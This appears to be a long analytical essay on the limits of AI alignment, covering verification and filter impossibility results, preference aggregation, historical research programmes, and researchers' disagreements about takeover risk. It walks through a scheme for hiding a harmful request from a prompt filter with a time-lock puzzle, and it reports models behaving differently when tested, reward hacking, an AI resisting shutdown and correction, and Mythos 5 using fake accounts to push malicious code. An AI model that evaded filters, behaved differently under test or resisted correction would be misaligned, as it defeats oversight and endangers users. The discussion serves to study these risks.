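A good checker can rule out most combinations without trying them. Guy Katz and colleagues, who proved a hardness result of this kind in 2017, also built a tool that verified properties of 300-unit networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. So some useful cases can be verified even though the general problem is NP-hard. Frontier models are vastly larger, however, and a rule against deceiving anyone is much harder to specify than a rule against coming too close to another aircraft.

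*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) describes three properties that a safety checker could have. A checker is *sound* if it never approves an unsafe system, *complete* if it approves every safe system, and *tractable* if it finishes in reasonable time. Under a standard assumption about computation, no general checker has all three.

Completeness is probably the best property to give up, since losing it means only that the checker sometimes rejects a safe system. Such rejections can still be a serious problem, because a guard that blocks every output is sound but useless. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proves that if a policy is undecidable, every sound guard must block infinitely many outputs that the policy allows. This might not matter if nobody wants those outputs.

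### Allowing a few failures

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that under general conditions, the impossibility results hold even if one allows a small error rate instead of demanding perfection. It calls its overall case "airtight".

This can't be true of every kind of error rate, because ordinary sampling gives a guarantee for any program. Suppose testers draw 300,000 inputs at random from those that a system will meet in use, and it handles all of them safely. If its true failure rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of such a clean record would be

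(1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 ≈ 0.05

The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. They don't even need to read the program.

This guarantee has its own assumptions, which can fail. Attackers don't choose inputs at random, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use, and failures may go unnoticed. Even if the assumptions hold, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about 10,000 failures in a billion uses. Großmann makes this point and adds that a failure can spread when AI systems copy themselves or learn from one another. A sampling guarantee is therefore much more useful for limiting a chatbot's everyday mistakes than for ruling out a disaster that must never happen.

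### Hiding a request from a filter

Companies also guard a model with separate filters. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no efficient prompt filter works. The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to make but takes many steps to solve, each of which must wait for the one before.

In a small example, the solver starts with 2, squares it ten times, and after each squaring keeps only the remainder on dividing by 33. The answer is 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 33 = 3 × 11, which gives a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and the remainders repeat every (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 powers. Since 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 on dividing by 20, the answer is 2^4 = 16. With huge primes and a billion squarings, the maker still needs only a moment, while everyone else has to do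 all the squarings.

An attacker can use such a puzzle like this:

1. The attacker locks a harmful request with a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. The locked request looks like random digits.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts normally chooses its words partly at random. The attacker uses the digits to make those choices, so the result reads like any other innocent prompt.
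3. The model works back from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter does much less computation than the model, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. It also requires a model that decodes hidden requests in this way. Ball and colleagues admit that such a model is contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had considered a theoretical curiosity.

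Ball and colleagues show that a filter that rephrases each prompt can also fail, if the hidden message survives the kinds of edit the filter makes. They also give a case where no efficient filter can catch harmful outputs, even one with more computing power than the model, because recognising the harm is as hard as solving a long puzzle. A more ordinary example of harm that is hard to recognise is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers.

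Filters clearly make things harder for real attackers, but these results show that they can't guarantee safety for every model. Ball and colleagues conclude that judgement has to be part of the model itself, which is an argument for spending on alignment and interpretability as well as on filters.

### How much agreement costs

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a conversation. N agents, some human and some AI, discuss M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. Each objective gives every possible situation a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, on each objective, any two of them very probably expect scores within ε of each other. Nayebi's general bound is that in the worst case they must exchange at least about

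M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

Higher precision adds little to the bound, since cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. Going from one objective to a thousand multiplies the bound by a thousand, which a computer can still handle easily. The bound becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives grows enormously, for instance if every possible situation needs its own. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but this requires human values to be that numerous and that unrelated, which the theorem doesn't establish.

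The N² scaling looks too pessimistic. The proof in an earlier version, Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), is about agents who each have a number and must all estimate a quantity based on the total. It adds up the communication needed for every pair of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but they can learn the total with 18 messages if nine report to the tenth, who sends each of them the answer. Communication then grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents instead of its square.

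A more worrying bound from Nayebi assumes that each message shifts beliefs only by a limited factor, and that the agents first reconcile their starting beliefs in a particular way. The amount of communication needed to reach agreement then also grows with the number of possible situations multiplied by how far apart the starting beliefs were. With 100 yes-or-no facts, there are about 10^30 possible situations. Agents that learn by sampling may miss a rare, dangerous one, and Nayebi infers that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when there are very many situations.

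The extra work disappears if everyone starts with the same beliefs, and the 2025 version suggests that models trained mostly on human writing may start with beliefs fairly close to ours. Nayebi recommends that testers search deliberately for dangerous situations instead of sampling evenly, and that developers use a short list of values that most people can accept. Nayebi has proposed such a list for making AI systems accept correction. The bounds are a better reason to pursue these practical suggestions than to despair.

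### Why behaviour doesn't reveal preferences

Seeking agreement on values assumes that people can report what they want. Another approach is to have an AI infer this from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that what people want can't be inferred from behaviour alone, however much of it the AI observes.

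People don't always choose what is best for them, so an observer has to infer both their reward function and their planner. The *reward function*, R, represents how much a person values each outcome. The *planner*, p, turns those values into choices and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the choices, p(R).

Suppose Sam always picks cake over fruit. Two explanations fit:

- Sam values cake at 1 and fruit at 0, and picks whatever he values most.
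- Sam values cake at −1 and fruit at 0, and picks whatever he values least.

Both predict cake every time. The second explanation comes from the first by reversing Sam's values and also reversing how he acts on them. In symbols, define the reversed planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so the two explanations agree about everything Sam will ever do, in any situation. That includes what he says, since speaking is behaviour too. An AI that believed the second explanation would helpfully take away his cake.

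The second explanation is absurd, but scientists' usual preference for simple theories doesn't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and reversing both parts adds almost nothing to that length. Some useless explanations are even simpler, such as one in which Sam wants nothing and just happens to act as he does. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of Sam would be longer because it has to describe his biases in detail. Even without that claim, the reversed explanation is enough to show that simplicity fails as a test.

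More data can settle many ordinary uncertainties. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has a strong poker hand and bets against Bob. She may want his money and think the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confidence that his hand is better. We could probably find out which by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. But this works only because we assume that she then acts on what she wants, and the reversed explanation denies that.

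When people infer what someone wants, they often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. For example, an AI could assume that people usually choose well when they have time to think and know the consequences, and that their regrets are evidence of mistakes. Language models are trained on many human judgements of this kind, which makes the assumptions much easier to supply than they were in 2017. Somebody still has to decide whether the AI should trust those judgements, and which ones to trust when people disagree.

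### Combining many people's preferences

Knowing exactly what each person wants still wouldn't determine what a shared AI system should do. Suppose three people are choosing how a chatbot should handle questions about drug doses, and rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Answer fully | Answer with warnings | Refuse |
| Ben | Answer with warnings | Refuse | Answer fully |
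| Chloe | Refuse | Answer fully | Answer with warnings |

A majority of people can prefer full answers to warnings while a second majority prefers warnings to refusal and a third prefers refusal to full answers. Majority voting then has no winner, because each option loses to one of the others. More data about people's preferences can't help, because the problem remains even when everyone's ranking is known.

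Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Ideally, a rule for combining rankings would meet three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. No one person should always get their way. With three or more options, no rule meets all three conditions and still gives a consistent ranking for every possible set of individual rankings.

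Similar results exist for AI training. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) cites work by Qiu showing that natural fairness and independence conditions can't be met together under realistic limits on learning. Großmann cites Ge and colleagues, who found that standard ways of turning many people's preferences into a reward model can violate basic consistency conditions. In *Position*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues argue that training on human ratings can't at once represent diverse values closely, keep data and computing needs manageable, and resist attack.

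There are several ways to avoid this problem, and each adds an assumption. If Chloe preferred warnings to full answers, warnings would beat both alternatives. More generally, majority voting works when the options lie on a line, say from permissive to strict, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Arrow's theorem concerns only rankings, so asking people to score options from 0 to 10 also avoids it, but this assumes that Ana's 8 means as much as Ben's 8. Many questions don't need a group decision, because each user's assistant can follow that user's wishes within shared limits.

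Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann replies that this moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. He is right, but the new problem may be easier. People who disagree deeply about policy often accept the result of an election, even though every voting system in use breaks at least one of Arrow's conditions.

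### Großmann's case and the replies to it

Großmann first asks what "misaligned" means. If we judge by results, we can call almost any harm unintended afterwards. He imagines an AI that invented the transformer in 2000. People would have called it aligned at the time, but might call it misaligned if transformers later did great damage. The alternative is to fix a target in advance, but people's values conflict and change over time. AI systems may also change those values, so a system could end up being judged by values it helped to create.

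Großmann's second argument is against guarantees. Even with a fixed target, proofs face the hardness results above, monitors miss things, and training generalises from a limited number of examples. He doesn't think this makes alignment research worthless, but he worries that waiting for a complete solution will delay other measures that society needs.

A vague target can still have clear violations, which weakens his first argument. People with very different values can agree that an AI shouldn't use fake accounts to push malicious code, as Mythos 5 did in July. Most failures that developers are trying to fix today are of this kind. The argument is much stronger against plans to give a superintelligence a permanent account of human values and let it act on that account without further correction.

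The best reply to his second argument is a proposal called *Guaranteed Safe AI*. It combines a model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that quantifies the risk. Großmann objects that the guarantee is only as good as the model of the world, which will be incomplete. For instance, an AI might help a drug company improve a harmless protein interaction that an undiscovered pathogen also relies on.

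All engineering guarantees are conditional in this way. A bridge's safety rating assumes certain loads and wind speeds, and we drive over bridges anyway. Conditional guarantees are less reassuring for very capable AI, because a misaligned system or a clever attacker might search for situations the designers left out. The guarantee would be most convincing for an AI with a narrow job, where the designers can list nearly everything that matters.

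### What the theorems exclude

| Excluded | Still open |
|---|---|
| A checker that is right about every possible program | A proof about one system that people designed to be checkable |
| A fast checker that is right about every neural network | A cautious checker that rejects some safe networks |
| A weak outside filter that works for every model | Filters that stop most attacks, and checks inside the model |
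| Learning what people want from behaviour alone | Learning it with stated assumptions about when people choose well |
| A rule for combining rankings that always meets Arrow's conditions | A procedure that people accept despite its flaws |

No amount of money will achieve the goals on the left. Few researchers pursue them in exactly that form, so the theorems rule out less current work than their titles suggest. They mainly help show what a plan has to assume, much as the theorems that ended Hilbert's programme did for the foundations of mathematics. For example, if a company promises that its filter makes any model safe, we can reject the promise without testing the filter.

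The goals on the right may still be very hard to achieve, because the absence of an impossibility proof is little evidence that something can be done. Nobody has shown how to make a frontier model checkable by design without losing most of its usefulness. Fair procedures for choosing an AI's values look more achievable, since people have centuries of experience with voting, courts and constitutions, though not with using them to govern something that can influence the voters.

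## What past research programmes got for their effort

Alignment research has had large budgets for only a few years, too short a time to show whether more effort will solve its hardest problems. Other fields have worked on hard problems for decades, with very uneven results.

In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, the American economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the Moon couldn't give many of its citizens safety, health and decent schools. Issues in Science and Technology's *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?* summarises his answer. The people behind the Moon landing largely agreed on the goal, had a decent idea of how to reach it, and could easily tell what worked. They could also divide the job into parts and define success for each. People who want to end urban poverty disagree about its causes and what would count as success, so extra money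 doesn't reliably produce know-how.

### Vaccines and reading lessons

Nelson (2002) argues in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* that schools are hard to improve because a method that succeeds in one classroom often fails in another. Nobody can specify exactly what the teacher did, and a lot depends on the other children and on life at home. The lasting effects can also take years to appear. Scurvy was much easier to deal with because lime juice prevented it and any ship's crew could repeat the treatment, long before anyone knew about vitamins.

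Nelson thinks that some fields improve quickly because they have strong science, but also that a field develops strong science partly because people can change what they do, get a clear result and repeat it.

In 2008 he and Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy researcher, published three rules in *Nature* for when research is likely to fix a social problem. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, quotes them in full. In plainer words, they are:

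- *The technology does most of the work.* It has to contain the link between cause and effect, so that success doesn't depend much on who uses it. A vaccine protects people even in a badly run health system.
- *People can agree on whether it worked.* The United States had almost 58,000 cases of polio in 1952 and none in 2000.
- *A standard technical core already exists.* Research helps most when it improves something that already works.

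Reading instruction does badly on all three. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* reports that no method has dominated for long, and that compelling evidence of improvement is lacking even over a century. Sarewitz thinks people should describe research on such problems as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure, and not promise results soon. He doesn't conclude that they should stop funding it.

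By these rules, some alignment work looks like vaccination, such as training away a fault that a benchmark can measure, while other work looks more like education. Nelson says methods that succeed in experimental schools have consistently been hard to reproduce elsewhere. Similarly, Mythos 5's good answers to direct questions did not predict how it behaved during a long hacking task.

Nelson points out that factories became easier to improve once their owners had standardised and mechanised the work, but few people would accept doing the same to children. AI developers have more freedom than teachers, because they can choose designs that are easier to test and monitor if they are willing to give up some performance.

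### The US war on cancer

The National Cancer Institute had a budget of roughly $230 million when President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. Its *FY2027 NCI Congressional Justification* implies a 2026 budget of $7.34 billion, about four times as much after inflation. Over roughly the same period, the five-year survival rate for all cancers combined rose from 49% to 70%, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026*. These rates allow for the deaths expected without cancer.

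The total combines some very different diseases. Five-year survival for childhood leukaemia rose from 50% in the mid-1970s to 89% in 2015–2021 (Cancer Research Institute, *Cancer in 2026*, 2026). The death rate from all childhood cancers has fallen by 69% since 1970, which the American Cancer Society attributes mainly to the large share of patients who took part in clinical trials. These trials usually compare a new treatment with the best existing one, so each success raises the standard for the next. Doctors can also count leukaemia cells in a blood or bone marrow sample and see within weeks whether a drug is working. Much of the improvement came from finding better combinations and doses of existing drugs, as the rule about a technical core would predict.

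Pancreatic cancer survival was 3% in the mid-1970s, 4% two decades later and 13% in the latest figures. Late diagnosis is part of the reason. Survival is 44% if doctors find the cancer before it spreads and 3% if it has reached distant organs. PanCAN's *The 5-year survival rate for pancreatic cancer remains at 13%* (2026) notes that there is still no screening test for the general population. PanCAN, an advocacy group, also says the disease has been underfunded. That may be true, which makes the comparison with leukaemia harder to interpret. Nelson makes a similar point about tropical diseases, where progress has been slow partly because drug companies saw little profit in poor countries.

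More than 90% of cases of the most common form of pancreatic cancer carry mutations in a family of genes called RAS. Biologists had known for decades that these mutations drive the disease, but could make little use of that knowledge until 2026. The RAS Initiative, a US government research programme, describes a trial of a drug called daraxonrasib in 500 previously treated patients whose cancer had spread. Median survival was 13.2 months with the drug and 6.6 months with chemotherapy, a much larger benefit than the trial's designers had planned for. US regulators approved the drug on 26 August (CBS News, *FDA approves new pancreatic cancer drug that could extend patients' lives*, 2026).

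Thirteen months is still a short time to live, and nobody yet knows how quickly tumours will become resistant. Drugs against one RAS mutation already worked in some lung cancers before this year, but RAS research would still have looked like a failure if judged only by pancreatic cancer survival. When the final measure isn't improving, it makes sense to ask whether researchers can do anything now that they couldn't do five years ago.

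Survival rates can also rise without anyone living longer. They measure time from diagnosis, so finding a cancer two years earlier adds two years of "survival" even if the patient dies on the same day they would have anyway. Screening also raises the rates by finding some cancers that would never have caused harm. These effects explain part of the rise in prostate cancer survival from 68% to 98%. Death rates avoid the problem, and ACS CAN (2026) reports that the overall US cancer death rate has fallen by 34% since 1991. That is real progress, though not all of it came from research, because Americans also smoke less.

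### Fusion power

Fusion power would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. Physicists have worked on it since the 1950s, and they have an unusually clear measure of progress:

gain = fusion energy released ÷ energy delivered to the fuel

In 1997 the JET reactor in England reached a gain of 0.67. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a tiny fuel capsule, released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of about 1.5. By April 2025 it had released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a gain of about 4.1.

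A gain above 1 is not enough for a working power source, because the formula leaves out the energy lost in making the laser beams. The facility's lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. The 2025 result returned about 3% of that energy, and a power plant would lose some of it when turning heat into electricity. Gain is still a fair measure of the physics, but a working power plant requires much more.

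Fusion does reasonably well on Sarewitz and Nelson's rules. A power plant would work whatever its customers believed, anyone could check whether it produced electricity, and physicists have been improving the same basic reactor design, the *tokamak*, since the 1960s. Yet after some 70 years of research, there is still no commercial fusion power. The rules may be useful for spotting problems that research can eventually solve, but not for estimating how long that will take.

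Part of the delay comes from having to build large reactors in sequence, because each takes a decade or more to build and its designers need results from the previous one. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, is expected to cost more than €20 billion, and under a schedule proposed in 2024 it won't run on full fusion fuel until 2039. Private companies had raised nearly $10 billion by mid-2025, partly in the hope that smaller machines would shorten this cycle.

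Low funding may also explain some of fusion's delay. In 1976 the US government's energy research agency drew up fusion plans for several levels of funding. It expected a demonstration plant around the 1990s at the most generous levels and none at the lowest. From the 1980s, budgets fell below even the lowest level, so fusion's record is poor evidence of what the more generous plans would have achieved.

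### Hilbert's programme

In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert wanted to put mathematics beyond doubt. He proposed writing all of it as formal axioms and rules, then proving that the rules could never produce a contradiction. The proof had to use only reasoning about finite strings of symbols that was simple enough for nobody to question.

A small group worked on Hilbert's programme for about a decade before Kurt Gödel ended it in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms that a program could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to build an arithmetical statement, G, that is true exactly when those axioms don't prove it. If the axioms proved G, G would be false. So if they prove only truths, they can't prove G, and G is therefore true. Gödel also showed that such axioms can't prove their own consistency. Hilbert's simple methods appear to be weaker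 than the axioms whose consistency they were supposed to prove, so they can't prove it either.

The programme still produced a lot for modest effort. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a mechanical procedure can settle every question about whole numbers that involves addition but not multiplication. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, using a principle stronger than Hilbert would have allowed. Alan Turing defined his abstract computer that year to answer one of Hilbert's questions. The idea of a proof as symbols that a machine can check eventually led to languages such as Lean. As with the impossibility theorems about AI, several narrower goals were achievable even though the general one was not.

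Sarewitz and Nelson's rules would not have helped Hilbert foresee that his programme would fail, though they wrote them for social problems, not mathematics. But because he said exactly what he wanted and which methods he would accept, Gödel could show within about ten years that it was impossible. Mathematicians with a vaguer aim, such as "sound foundations", could have carried on indefinitely without learning that they had failed.

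### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Even in fields that keep improving, each step may take more effort than the last. The best-known evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Among other cases, they studied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued for decades, but by the 2010s it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity, or progress per researcher, halved about every 13 years in the US economy as a whole.

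If alignment works the same way, steady improvement in scores could depend on a steady increase in effort, and would slow if budgets stayed level. That is a reasonable warning, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains that measured growth in research effort depends heavily on who is counted. Suppose a new speciality grows from 10 researchers to 180, while 1,000 people in related fields also do work that helps. The number of specialists rises 18-fold, but the total including related fields rises only 17%, from 1,010 to 1,180. Alignment has this problem, since one can count either the few dozen people working directly on superintelligence or the several hundred working on alignment of any kind.

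A count of researchers also misses other inputs, such as better equipment and more computing power. Bloom and his colleagues knew about these difficulties. They wanted to include the falling price of light but gave up because they couldn't construct a series that captured all the relevant research, from electric generators to LEDs. They could report only cases with usable data, and those cases may not be typical.

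Erdil and colleagues point out a more basic problem. In practice, often no measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. The data are usually too noisy to show how much a given increase in effort achieves, even in fields with much longer records than alignment, so this result doesn't mean that research is useless.

The result also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, so doubling the count added about 2,300. Doubling the count on a large modern chip adds tens of billions, so each researcher now adds far more transistors than in 1971. Percentages are probably the better measure for chips, but it's less obvious what to measure in alignment. Cutting a failure rate from 10% to 1% is the same percentage reduction as cutting it from 1% to 0.1%, but it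 prevents ten times as many failures.

### Theory or trial and error

In the 2026 discussion under *PSA*, alignment researchers also drew on older technologies to argue about whether anyone could work out how to align a superintelligence before building one. One commenter claimed that since the 18th century, practically every major science had grown through trial and error guided by a narrow understanding, with deep theory usually coming much later. Others gave the examples of steam engines, which came about a century before thermodynamics, and canning, which came about 50 years before germ theory explained why it worked.

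General relativity is a counterexample, since Einstein derived it largely from abstract principles. He predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. But the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft are closer to the alignment problem than relativity is, because relativity is a theory and nobody had to build anything dangerous to find it.

A useful test, proposed by a commenter, is to imagine that either theory or experiment had been extremely expensive and ask whether the project would still have been possible. The commenter thought that if experiments had been very expensive, both technologies might still have been feasible at 10 to 100 times the price, but that without theory, no realistic budget would have been enough and no government would have paid for the attempt.

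The argument about stealth was over what makes an aircraft hard to see on radar. The commenter who defended theory said that shape, which engineers can calculate, reduces the radar signature 1,000 to 10,000 times, while absorbent material, which they improve by trial and error, reduces it about 10 times. When asked for a source, the commenter cited Denys Overholser, who helped design the first stealth aircraft, but couldn't find the page. A comparison of two aircraft gives the claim some indirect support. The SR-71, an earlier spy plane 108 feet long, still had the radar signature of a small propeller plane after a great deal of trial and error. The F-117, whose flat panels came from computer calculations, was probably far harder to detect.

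On the bomb, the critic first replied that physicists built the Chicago Pile, the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction, before they had a developed theory of reactors. The critic had to withdraw that claim and instead made it about the experimental uranium piles of 1939–1941. Physicists also had to measure some essential quantities, such as how readily a nucleus absorbs a neutron, because they could not calculate them from theory. Another commenter answered that the physicists already understood chain reactions and knew what to measure.

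Both sides were partly right, because building the atomic bomb took both theory and experiment. In 1944, measurements on small samples of plutonium from a reactor showed that the planned plutonium bomb would start reacting too early and fizzle. The physicists switched to a more complicated design and tested it in full in July 1945. They trusted the simpler uranium bomb enough that the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without a full test. So theory can make an untested device work the first time, if someone has safely measured the right things beforehand.

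One wrong assumption can cause serious harm even in a field with some of the best-tested theory in science. In 1954 American designers expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release about 6 megatons. It released 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. The fallout harmed islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The difficulty in alignment is knowing what to measure. A plutonium nucleus behaves the same way in a laboratory sample as in a bomb, so measurements of small samples also apply to the bomb. Nobody has identified a property of today's models that will reliably be the same in a superintelligence. If someone found one, theorists could build on it and experimenters could test it safely.

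### Where the comparisons break down

These examples are not a sound basis for estimating the odds of success. People remember cancer research, fusion and Hilbert's programme because they were large or ended dramatically. Thousands of smaller efforts faded away, and nobody recorded what they cost. Perhaps most of those were hopeless, or perhaps a little more money would have saved them.

Hindsight makes the differences look more predictable than they were. In the early 1960s, most children with leukaemia died soon after diagnosis, and many doctors thought aggressive treatment was cruel. Yet the reasons the disease now seems tractable mostly existed then. Even Nelson, who has thought carefully about this question, has a mixed record. In 2002 he named breast and prostate cancers as examples that had resisted a cure. They still kill many people, but five-year survival for breast cancer is now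 92%, and earlier detection doesn't explain all of the improvement. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), he called global warming a prime example of a challenge where new technology had been hard to achieve. Over the following decade, the cost of solar power fell by roughly 90%. Progress on a problem that looks stuck can begin for reasons few people expected, so it would be unwise to write off an alignment problem after a few slow years.

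Some differences should also make alignment easier. A cancer trial needs five years to measure five-year survival, while an AI agent can train a small model and score it in half an hour. Researchers can copy a model exactly, change one thing and run it again, which no teacher can do with a class.

However, a model that recognises a test might behave better until the test ends. A tumour may evolve resistance to a drug, but it can't change its behaviour because it is in a clinical trial. Improvements in measured alignment are therefore harder to trust than falls in cancer death rates.

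The most important difference is the chance to learn from failure. Doctors learned to treat leukaemia through trials in which many children died, and each result improved the next trial. One commenter on *PSA* pointed out that an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed only five people, so work on explosives could continue. Another argued that experimenting on a superintelligence means building "the thing that kills us", so theory is the better option despite its poor record. The usual reply is that researchers can make their mistakes on weaker systems, and that delay can't last forever. If that is right, the histories of medicine and engineering are fairly good guides to alignment. But if the decisive failures appear only in systems too powerful to correct, a field could meet all of Sarewitz and Nelson's rules until then and still fail, with no chance to try again.

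## Where alignment researchers disagree about what effort can solve

Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, says in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned, while Greenblatt thinks they seem pretty misaligned. Both expect the worst difficulties to come later, when models are too capable for people to oversee. The bigger disagreements are about how much today's work helps with that later problem.

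### The case that today's progress won't carry over

Nate Soares gave the best-known version of this case in 2022. Soares argues roughly as follows:

1. At some point, a model starts to do well far outside its training, in fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, though nobody trained it for its most impressive feats.
2. This happens because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully.
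3. Nothing comparable pulls the model's goals towards the ones its developers want, since those lessons are useful for almost any goal.
4. A capable model with other goals has reasons to avoid shutdown and correction, so its new abilities work against the good habits its developers trained into it.

He calls this change a *sharp left turn*. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and hunger and sexual desire led them to do that well enough. When their descendants became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms rather than making reproduction their goal.

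Soares calls alignment a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, though a trickier one because people probably have to master it before they have much experience with general AI. He doesn't think it is extraordinarily hard, but he was pessimistic because almost nobody seemed to be working on the hard part. In August 2025 he, Yudkowsky and four others co-wrote a starker statement, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

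The evolutionary argument rests on a single example, and natural selection can't look ahead. Soares grants that people have a better chance because they can foresee these difficulties and adjust how they train models. Developers can also compare versions of a model and inspect its internals. The example is good evidence that goals can fail to keep up with abilities, but much weaker evidence that they usually will.

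### Christiano's defence of incremental work

Paul Christiano replied to this kind of pessimism in June 2026, in the discussion under *PSA*. He thinks many techniques and lessons from current systems will probably stay important as AI gets more powerful, including scalable oversight, interpretability and the study of how honesty generalises. He has spent a lot of time on the standard arguments against this view and finds them unpersuasive.

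He wrote that machine learning researchers and policymakers predictably underrate foundational theoretical work. He also sees a real chance that other methods will never work particularly well, or will break down during an *intelligence explosion*, when AI systems rapidly build better AI.

Part of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Another commenter pointed out that it could mean methods that work on AI of any ability, or methods that work on the earliest superintelligent systems for long enough that those systems can align their successors. Today's methods might achieve the second goal but not the first. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, they will probably fail at both.

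By November 2026 Christiano sounded much more alarmed. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him telling an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military.

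Christiano, interviewed in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and higher if developers press on at full speed. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the overall chance of disaster in that case as 50%. Patel also reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

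This is consistent with what he said in June, because his warning is largely about speed, and incremental work can lower the risk and still come too late. He sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which might take six to 12 months, and he admits that few people share this view.

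Other researchers also disagree about how fast AI will advance. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They also disagree about how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice.

### What would settle the carry-over dispute

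Soares said in advance that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He couldn't say which thresholds, but he hoped to know them when he saw them. Models giving good answers to moral questions wouldn't change his mind, because he expects them to get better at that anyway. He concedes that we already have most of the early warning he expected, so sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late.

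Models that prove famous conjectures have surely passed some threshold that would have looked important in 2022. None has permanently escaped human control, which is modest evidence against alignment failing suddenly at such a threshold. But Mythos 5's attack in July fits a milder version of Soares's view, in which ability on long tasks improves faster than good behaviour.

Christiano doesn't seem to have published a matching list. The strongest evidence against his side would be a run of alignment methods that worked on one generation of models and failed on the next, especially if nobody could explain why. Repeated correct predictions of which methods would keep working on the next generation would count in his favour. Researchers could keep such a record now by writing down their predictions before each new model arrives. Even a long run of successes wouldn't fully answer Soares, because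 no earlier model would have been capable of a takeover.

### Leike's plan for an AI alignment researcher

In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Leike sets the goal of a trusted AI researcher as good as human ones. He argues that people then wouldn't have to align superintelligence themselves, because if they could work out how to do it, the model could too.

The argument assumes that researchers of human ability could solve the problem. Leike and Soares are closest to agreement on this point, since Soares also thinks people can master the subject. Nobody has shown the assumption to be true, but the known impossibility theorems don't rule it out.

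The model would also have to be good at the whole job of research. Leike reports that every Claude model since Sonnet 3.7 has passed his team's interview on research brainstorming. By January, Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of its transcripts. But an interview is a weak test of research ability. When Kirgis and colleagues later gave agents two open-ended research questions, experts rejected both of the resulting papers. Leike suggests that agents try many ideas and filter the results, but this helps only if someone can recognise the good ones.

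People would then have to know they could trust it. Leike expects them to be able to check its work, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt they could. Skill at research wouldn't be evidence of good motives. Leike himself says it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart.

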